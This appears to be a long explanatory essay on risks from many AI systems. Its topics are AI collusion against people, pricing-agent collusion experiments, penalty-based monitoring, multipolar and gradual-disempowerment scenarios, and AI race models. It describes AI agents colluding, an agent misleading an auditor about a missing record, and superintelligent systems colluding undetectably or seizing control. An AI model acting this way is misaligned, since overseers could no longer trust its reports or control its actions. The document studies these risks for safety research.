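Two rival AI systems would both prefer an even chance of taking control to leaving people in charge. They may fight each other later, but that would be too late to help people. Only systems with exactly opposed goals gain nothing by cooperating.

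Yudkowsky doubts that today's training methods could produce such precise opposites. One of his critics replied that reversing an aim is easy, since a developer can change the sign of the reward. That reverses the reward as written, but each system may learn an aim somewhat different from its reward, so the two could still have something in common. Building exact opposites is also dangerous, because the exact opposite of a system that wanted people to flourish would want them to suffer.

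People don't need systems with exactly opposite goals if they can offer a system more than the other systems can. If 20 systems expect equal chances of ending up in control, each expects a 5% chance, compared with 50% if there are two. A system with modest wants might prefer a secure income from people to a 5% chance of control. But a system that wants as many resources as possible would probably value a 5% chance of controlling everything far more than anything people could offer.

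A group might also include some systems that are partly on people's side. Those systems would have reason to ally with people against the others, and their aims might not all be wrong in the same way. This is a reason to want variety among the systems, but only if the methods for giving AI good motives have worked at least partly.

### What pricing programs did

Simple programs have learned to keep prices high without being told to. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes two experiments that later studies build on. In the first, from 2020, Calvano and co-authors used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices, records what each one earns in each situation, and gradually settles on the best. Two such programs that couldn't communicate learned to charge more than competition would allow. If one undercut the other, the other punished it, and then both returned to the high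 price.

In the second study, from 2024, Fish and co-authors had GPT-4 agents set prices in the same kind of market for 300 periods and told them to maximise long-run profit. Prices soon rose above the competitive level, and the agents' written plans mentioned the danger of a price war.

Some economists suspect that the learning programs kept prices high partly because they hadn't tried enough alternatives. But Lee also cites evidence from real markets. Assad and co-authors found that German petrol stations' margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

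Keppo and colleagues tested the effect of the number of sellers, using copies of an open DeepSeek model. They ran each market ten times for up to 1,000 periods. They compared every price with the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers join. The table therefore adds a comparison with the competitive price for the actual number of sellers, calculated from the demand formula in their experiment.

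| Sellers | Average price | Reported rise above competitive price | Rise above competitive price for that number | Periods until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | Never |

Adding sellers beyond three made collusion weaker and slower, as Drexler would expect. But with the corrected comparison, four sellers did about as well as two, and five still charged well above the competitive price. Prices never settled with five sellers, so their result is the average of the lowest price on offer at the end of each run.

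Some differences between two sellers also weakened collusion. When one seller pursued only immediate profit, prices were 10% above the competitive level instead of 22%. When one seller had no access to the other's past prices, they were 7% above it. A language model paired with a Q-learning program never reached a stable high price. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one left prices 21% above the competitive level, because the larger one set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow. A gap in ability may therefore make little difference if the systems have the same information and the same goal.

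Experiments with people suggest that having more sellers makes collusion harder, but that communication can remove this effect. In *An Experimental Test of Tradeoffs between Discount Rates and Number of Firms*, which compared markets with two, three and four sellers, prices were lower when there were more sellers. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) compared groups of two, four and six firms. Pairs colluded most easily when firms couldn't communicate, but the number of firms made no significant difference once they could exchange messages. Adding more AI systems might likewise do little to prevent collusion if they could communicate freely.

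### Mixing models from different companies

Lee tested whether using a variety of models prevents collusion, with the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Each market had four sellers that couldn't communicate, and Lee ran every combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time. A collusion index of 0 means the sellers earned the competitive profit, and 1 means they earned as much as a monopoly. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

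| Models running the four sellers | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |

The GPT sellers were not competing. Their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying, which hurt profits as well as customers.

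Mixing models from different companies didn't by itself reduce collusion. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini and Claude colluded more together than either did alone. Only the market with one of each model was significantly more competitive, and that result was no longer significant after Lee corrected for seven comparisons (p rose from 0.017 to 0.117).

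The sellers also didn't behave as the repeated-game model predicts. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude cut their prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. They had settled on a high price and mostly kept it, without the threat of retaliation that is supposed to sustain collusion. The 1 − 1/n threshold may therefore be a poor guide to how language models behave. However, Lee used small models with as little reasoning as possible, and more capable ones may calculate more carefully.

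### Rules with penalties

Companies can also collude by dividing up a market. In 2024 Lin and co-authors had language models run two companies that could each make the same two products. Each company could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival could. In all ten runs, each company soon specialised in its cheaper product, without communicating with the other. Ordinary competition also produces some specialisation, so *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) measured how far companies specialised beyond that level.

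The experiment used six pairs of models, three with the same model on both sides and three with models from different developers. The pairs ran 90 times under each of three arrangements: no rules, a written instruction not to collude, and public rules with penalties. In the third, an ordinary program monitored the quantities the companies produced. If the pattern suggested collusion, the program issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension from the market. Companies that changed their behaviour could regain good standing.

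| Arrangement | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Public rules and penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

Pairs from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, which agrees with Lee's overall result. Penalties greatly reduced collusion in both kinds of pair. The program had to intervene in 81 of the 90 runs, so the models still behaved as though they were trying to divide the market.

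The written ban had no reliable effect here. But in a test by Keppo and colleagues, with only five runs per condition, an instruction to avoid collusion cut the prices charged by two GPT-5 Mini sellers from 2.31 to 1.04, below the competitive price of 1.47. So an instruction can work very well in one setting and fail in another, and an overseer wouldn't know in advance which to expect.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) comes closer to the problem of AI systems that check one another, because its agents gave verdicts on a partner's work. Agents with a history of colluding accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without seeing the record that would have shown whether the work was sound, while fresh agents accepted 5 of 60. When an auditor asked, none of the colluding agents covered for its partner, and they said that the record hadn't arrived. When the channel between the agents was closed, those that had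 colluded accepted only 4 of 60. Limiting communication and questioning each agent separately both worked, but these agents were not trying hard to hide anything.

Penalties deter a system only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is at least as large as the gain from colluding. If collusion is worth 100 and the chance of detection is 25%, the penalty must be at least 400. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could detect collusion because it appeared in public production figures. A superintelligence might collude in a way that no detector measures. If the chance of detection were 1%, the penalty would have to be at least 10,000, and a system that expected to take control would not expect to face it.

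## Many AI systems with different owners

Penalties prevent collusion only if someone has the power to impose them. If rival companies and governments each owned a superintelligence, they might use their systems to restrain one another. Researchers use the term "multipolar" for a world with several powerful systems and no dominant one, and they disagree about whether people would be safe in it.

### The case for a balance of power

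Suppose ten owners in different countries have systems of about equal ability and equal computing power. A system that tried to seize control would have to defeat the other nine, whose owners would have strong reason to resist. It could probably get more of what it wants by trading. The owners would also keep courts and property rights working, because each needs contracts that its rivals will honour. Hanson's argument that AIs would keep the peace through existing institutions is strongest in a world like this.

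Each owner could also have its system examine what the other systems produce. People can't tell on their own whether a drug designed by a superintelligence is safe, but a system of equal ability might be able to, and its owner would profit from exposing a rival's dangerous product.

Competition also restrains the owners. A company or government with the only superintelligence could ignore courts and voters, but if there were ten owners, the customers and allies of any one of them could switch to another. Mistakes also do less damage, because if one system had a slightly wrong idea of human welfare, the other nine could limit the harm.

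Whether having many AI systems makes a disaster less likely depends on how many harmful systems it takes to cause one. Suppose each system has a 20% chance of having harmful aims. With one system, the risk of disaster is 20%. The table shows the risk with ten.

| | Each system's aims are independent | All ten share the same flaw, or none has it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most of the ten are harmful | 0.6% | 20% |
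| Chance that at least one is harmful | 89% | 20% |

If the well-behaved systems can restrain the others, ten independent systems reduce the danger from 20% to less than 1%. If one harmful system can do permanent damage alone, for instance by releasing an engineered virus, ten systems are far more dangerous than one. Companies that use similar training methods may also produce systems with the same flaw, in which case the number of systems makes little difference.

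Supporters of a balance of power often point to nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. But the leaders who held back knew that they might die in the retaliation, and an AI system with copies in many places would have less to fear. Deterrence can also fail by accident. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) imagines two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons and threaten total destruction in response to an attack. One country's detection system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but the system misinforms them and they follow their orders to retaliate, with the same result.

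### When competition doesn't need people

A balance of power among AI systems doesn't protect people who are caught between them, even if none of the systems is hostile to people. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in *Thinking inside the box* that humans could become casualties of a competition that none of the AIs wanted.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares human workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s, because engines did the horses' work more cheaply. If an AI worker costs $1 an hour to run, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than that for the same work. Competition among AI owners protects customers from high prices, but it would also push wages down further.

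Unlike horses, people own property, and an economy run by superintelligent systems might grow so much that even a small shareholder would become rich. Bostrom worries about how long this could last. People without shares would depend on gifts or benefits, and everyone's property would be secure only while far more capable systems continued to respect the law. Owners could also copy AI workers until each earned barely enough to cover its own running costs. In the most extreme case, competition removes everything that isn't profitable, including consciousness, and leaves a rich economy with nobody to enjoy it, which Bostrom compares to a Disneyland without children.

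### A disaster with no culprit

Critch describes how companies could reach a similar end even if each one makes sensible decisions. In this scenario, software firms sell a tool that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can do most of their work. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another because they negotiate fastest, and eventually they form a "production web" that needs no outside suppliers.

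Goods become cheap and plentiful, so nobody can persuade a court that customers have been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones and then relax their own. All the versions end in extinction. Critch calls this kind of process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it survives the loss of any one participant and that different participants can carry out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one person wanders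 off. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. He concludes that correcting or shutting down a particular company's AI wouldn't be enough, and people would also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

A company whose AI really served its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade in the same network, but the stories leave open why it would use up the oxygen its shareholders need. One possible answer is that the AI doesn't serve them. In Critch's stories, the companies' real objectives are opaque networks of numbers, tuned to whatever was productive in the early years. Another possible answer is that a factory owner keeps all the profit from polluting but suffers only a small part of the harm. Governments already use pollution laws to deal with that problem, so the outcome depends on whether they could still enforce such laws against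 the production web.

### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how governments might lose that ability, or the will to use it, even if no AI system seeks power. People influence economies and states deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these institutions need them. A government funded by taxes on wages has to keep its workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour about 60%.

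If AI systems do most of the work, institutions stop needing people, and people's deliberate attempts to influence those institutions become less effective. A strike achieves nothing if the employer can start more copies of an AI worker. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies can spend their growing wealth on shaping laws and opinion. Once students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, which makes the profession more dependent on AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this loss of influence, and they know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

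People might become richer while this happens, which would make it hard to notice. Suppose they receive 60% of an economy's income and AI-run businesses receive the rest. If people's income grows by 3% a year and the businesses' income by 30%, then after 20 years people are about 80% richer, but their share of total income has fallen to 1.4%. In a worse version, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

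Governments could prevent much of this by giving every citizen a share in the AI companies. Oil states are a partial test of whether citizens keep their influence when the state doesn't need their taxes. Many oil-rich governments give their citizens little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So democratic institutions can survive if they are strong before the money arrives. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers, and a state with advanced AI might not.

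*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption. A war, a recession or a public backlash could interrupt it. A slow loss of influence also gives people more chances to react than a sudden attack, provided they notice it while they can still respond.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Owners of well-behaved AI could try to keep their influence by copying their rivals' strategies. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) sets out the premise that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a comparable strategy that gains about as much.

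Suppose people and their AI systems control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned system controls 1%. If people divide into 99 equal groups, each has as much as the unaligned system. Each group can follow an equivalent strategy, such as building chip factories if the unaligned system does, so people should keep about 99% of the influence. People don't have to decide in advance what the future should look like, because their systems can gather resources for them to use later.

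The assumption fails if caution slows people down, because small differences in growth compound. If the rival's resources grow by 30% a year and people's grow by 20%, the rival catches up in about 57 years. At 100% and 50%, it takes 16 years. People could fall behind by waiting for committees to approve each step, or by spending money on living well instead of reinvesting it.

In the discussion below the essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that deference is a handicap, because an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that plans ruthlessly, and a person may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that the AI wouldn't wait for narrow instructions such as "start a car company". Its user would ask it to make money and make sure she kept control of it, and the AI would work out which resources mattered. Wei Dai suspected that this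 answer relied on two meanings of what a user wants, a narrow one that makes the AI look safe and a broad one that makes it look competitive. Letting an AI decide what gives its user lasting control requires much of the trust that deference was supposed to make unnecessary.

Some strategies can't be copied. A system that doesn't breathe can threaten to poison the air, but people can't make the same threat without risking their own lives. A sudden attack could also decide the outcome before anyone could respond. Christiano himself worried that some people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

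### A race in which safety costs speed

Keeping up with a rival may also mean copying its recklessness. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple model to calculate how far teams would go. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
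3. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. A larger μ makes skill matter more and cutting corners matter less.

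Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n with n teams, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain, εse/μ, equals the cost, ε/n. Each therefore chooses

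s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more.

If every team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, and the most capable team always wins.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team still wins, but it sets its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team could overtake it while still taking some precautions.

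The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from these formulas, when μ is 2. At that value, dropping all precautions makes up for half of the largest possible difference in skill.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing about capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
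| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race to build AI, disaster is more likely when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them, and, to the researchers' surprise, when teams know more about capability. Two teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capability both choose complete safety. Once they have that information, being weak or in a close race gives a team a reason to cut corners on safety.

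Adding teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, skill matters a great deal (μ is 6) and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust between them and favouring research where cutting corners gives little advantage. Their model describes a single race with one winner, so it doesn't cover cases where teams learn from small accidents or where second place is still worth having. A stable balance of power would make losing less bad, which in the model means less enmity and less risk.

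### Which problems grow with numbers

A race is one way systems with different owners can harm one another's interests. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict as three kinds of failure. Miscoordination means that systems with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two driverless cars swerve to the same side to avoid each other, while conflict means that systems with different goals fail to cooperate.

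Adding systems often makes collusion harder, but it tends to make miscoordination and conflict more common, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and 1,000 form 499,500. If each pair had a one in a million chance each day of a dispute that escalated out of control, ten systems would have one about every 61 years, and 1,000 would have one about every two days. The real increase would be smaller if, as is possible, most pairs never deal with each other.

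Making every system obey its owner wouldn't end conflict, because two obedient systems could still fight if their owners wanted the same territory. Hammond and colleagues expect competition to favour systems that act without waiting for a person. Systems that react quickly to one another can produce sudden instability. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour, partly because trading programs were responding to one another.

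More intelligence may not prevent AI systems with different owners from producing bad results together. In an example from Trivedi and colleagues, competing AI assistants make restaurant reservations their users don't need, to secure the best tables. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though each system did its job well. The harder a system exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour, the faster they change that behaviour, so a more capable system may disrupt an arrangement sooner.

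### Cooperation in groups of language models

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) tested whether language models can share a limited resource by having five AI agents fish in a simulated lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to 100 tonnes, so each agent can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock recovers to only 80 tonnes after the first month and 40 after the second. In the third month they try to take 60 tonnes and empty the lake.

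Only the most capable models kept the fish from running out, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to one another and when they considered what would happen if everyone fished as they did. These models dated from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may handle the arithmetic much better. It is harder to know whether models that understood the arithmetic would restrain themselves if they expected others to cheat.

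Greater reasoning ability doesn't guarantee that AI agents will cooperate. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose how much to contribute to a fund that benefited the whole group. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, contributed less than some ordinary language models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes studied groups in which each agent could give resources to a partner, who received double the amount. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over successive generations than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. When agents could give up resources to punish others, only the Claude groups benefited. Results also varied between groups of the same model, so one successful trial is weak evidence about the next.

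Groups can also develop habits that none of their members had. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Whole groups settled on one name without any central instruction. Some groups consistently favoured particular names though their members showed no preference when tested alone, and a committed minority could make a group switch. An owner who tests only its own system could therefore miss both the group's habits and a rival's attempt to change them.

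These experiments used small stakes and mostly put copies of one model together. Rival owners' systems would have different instructions, much more to gain by cheating, and possibly the ability to read or predict one another.

### Agreeing not to build

If a race makes everyone less safe, the owners could agree to slow down or not to build superintelligence at all. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, treats such a race as a coordination failure with five conditions: many independent actors are involved, each one's choice harms the others, each does better by going ahead whatever the others do, all would do better if all held back, and agreements are hard to enforce.

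Dasdan argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons because civilian and military uses are difficult to separate, inspectors can't easily verify compliance and entry is cheap. He cites drone use by Russia and Ukraine, which grew from dozens a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on limiting such weapons, as evidence that competition overrides good intentions. The claim about cheap entry is weakest for leading models, because training one takes billions of dollars' worth of chips that only a few companies can make.

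Whether each country does better by building superintelligence depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Suppose two countries each decide whether to build it. If neither does, both get 0. If only one does, it gets 10 and the other gets −5. If both do, each has an even chance of coming first. If anyone builds it, there is also some chance of a catastrophe in which both countries lose 100 and any gains are cancelled.

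| Chance of catastrophe if anyone builds | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival builds | What both countries would prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.4% | Build | Build | Both build |
| 2.4% to 9.1% | Build | Build | Neither builds |
| Above 9.1% | Hold back | Build | Neither builds |

If the risk is between 2.4% and 9.1%, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement needs penalties strong enough to prevent cheating. Above 9.1%, each country builds only out of fear that the other will, so reliable inspection might be enough. The thresholds depend on the invented payoffs, but leaders who disagree about the risk will also disagree about what kind of treaty they need. Christiano estimates the chance of a takeover at above 10% without precautions, which would put both countries in the last row.

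### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put the risk far higher. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training without choosing the goals the systems end up with. A superintelligence with strange goals would use resources that people need to survive, and people would get no second attempt. They expect the same outcome whoever wins the race to build it.

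One proposal is an international ban on building AI far more intelligent than humans. Countries would jointly monitor powerful AI chips, and the limit for anyone outside the system could be as low as eight of the best chips from 2024. They would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because these would let a builder use fewer chips. As a last resort, countries would have to be willing to destroy an unmonitored data centre by force.

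Industry leaders proposed milder measures in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Christiano proposed a pause in November.

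Later in September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The United States and China also agreed that month to open a channel for discussing AI incidents. Such steps could build trust between countries that would each hold back if they were sure the other would too. They help much less in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no penalty.

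### The case for continuing

Many people who want to continue development say that rivals won't stop, so a pause by careful developers would let careless ones take the lead. This is a strong objection to stopping alone, and the table supports it, since a developer whose rival builds does best by building too. The objection is weaker against a verified agreement that covers every leading developer. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. A company can delay its own product, but the race model suggests that it will do so less often when a rival is close behind.

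Delay also has a downside, because about 60 million people die each year and a superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. If it would prevent half, a one-year pause would lead to 30 million more deaths. But the world has more than 8 billion people, so a pause that reduced the chance of human extinction by about 0.4 percentage points would save as many lives on average, without counting future generations. The objection to a pause therefore depends on people learning little during it, and it is weak if even a modest amount of safety research would reduce the risk.

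Some researchers doubt that pausing AI development would make people safer, because researchers can learn how advanced systems fail only by building and testing them. Chips would also keep improving during a pause, so development might jump ahead once it ended. A limit on computing power would reduce that jump, and researchers could keep testing existing models. Neither a pause nor a limit would reveal failures that appear only in more capable systems.

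Others object to what enforcement would require. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient to AI than stop it from spreading, because restrictions concentrate power and fail badly once someone gets around them. An authority able to inspect every large data centre, and destroy those whose owners refuse, could become the dominant power that a multipolar world is supposed to prevent. Supporters of a treaty could answer that inspectors would only need to monitor a few chip manufacturers and large data centres, and that several countries could share control of the inspections. That answer weakens each year as more efficient training reduces the number of chips developers need.
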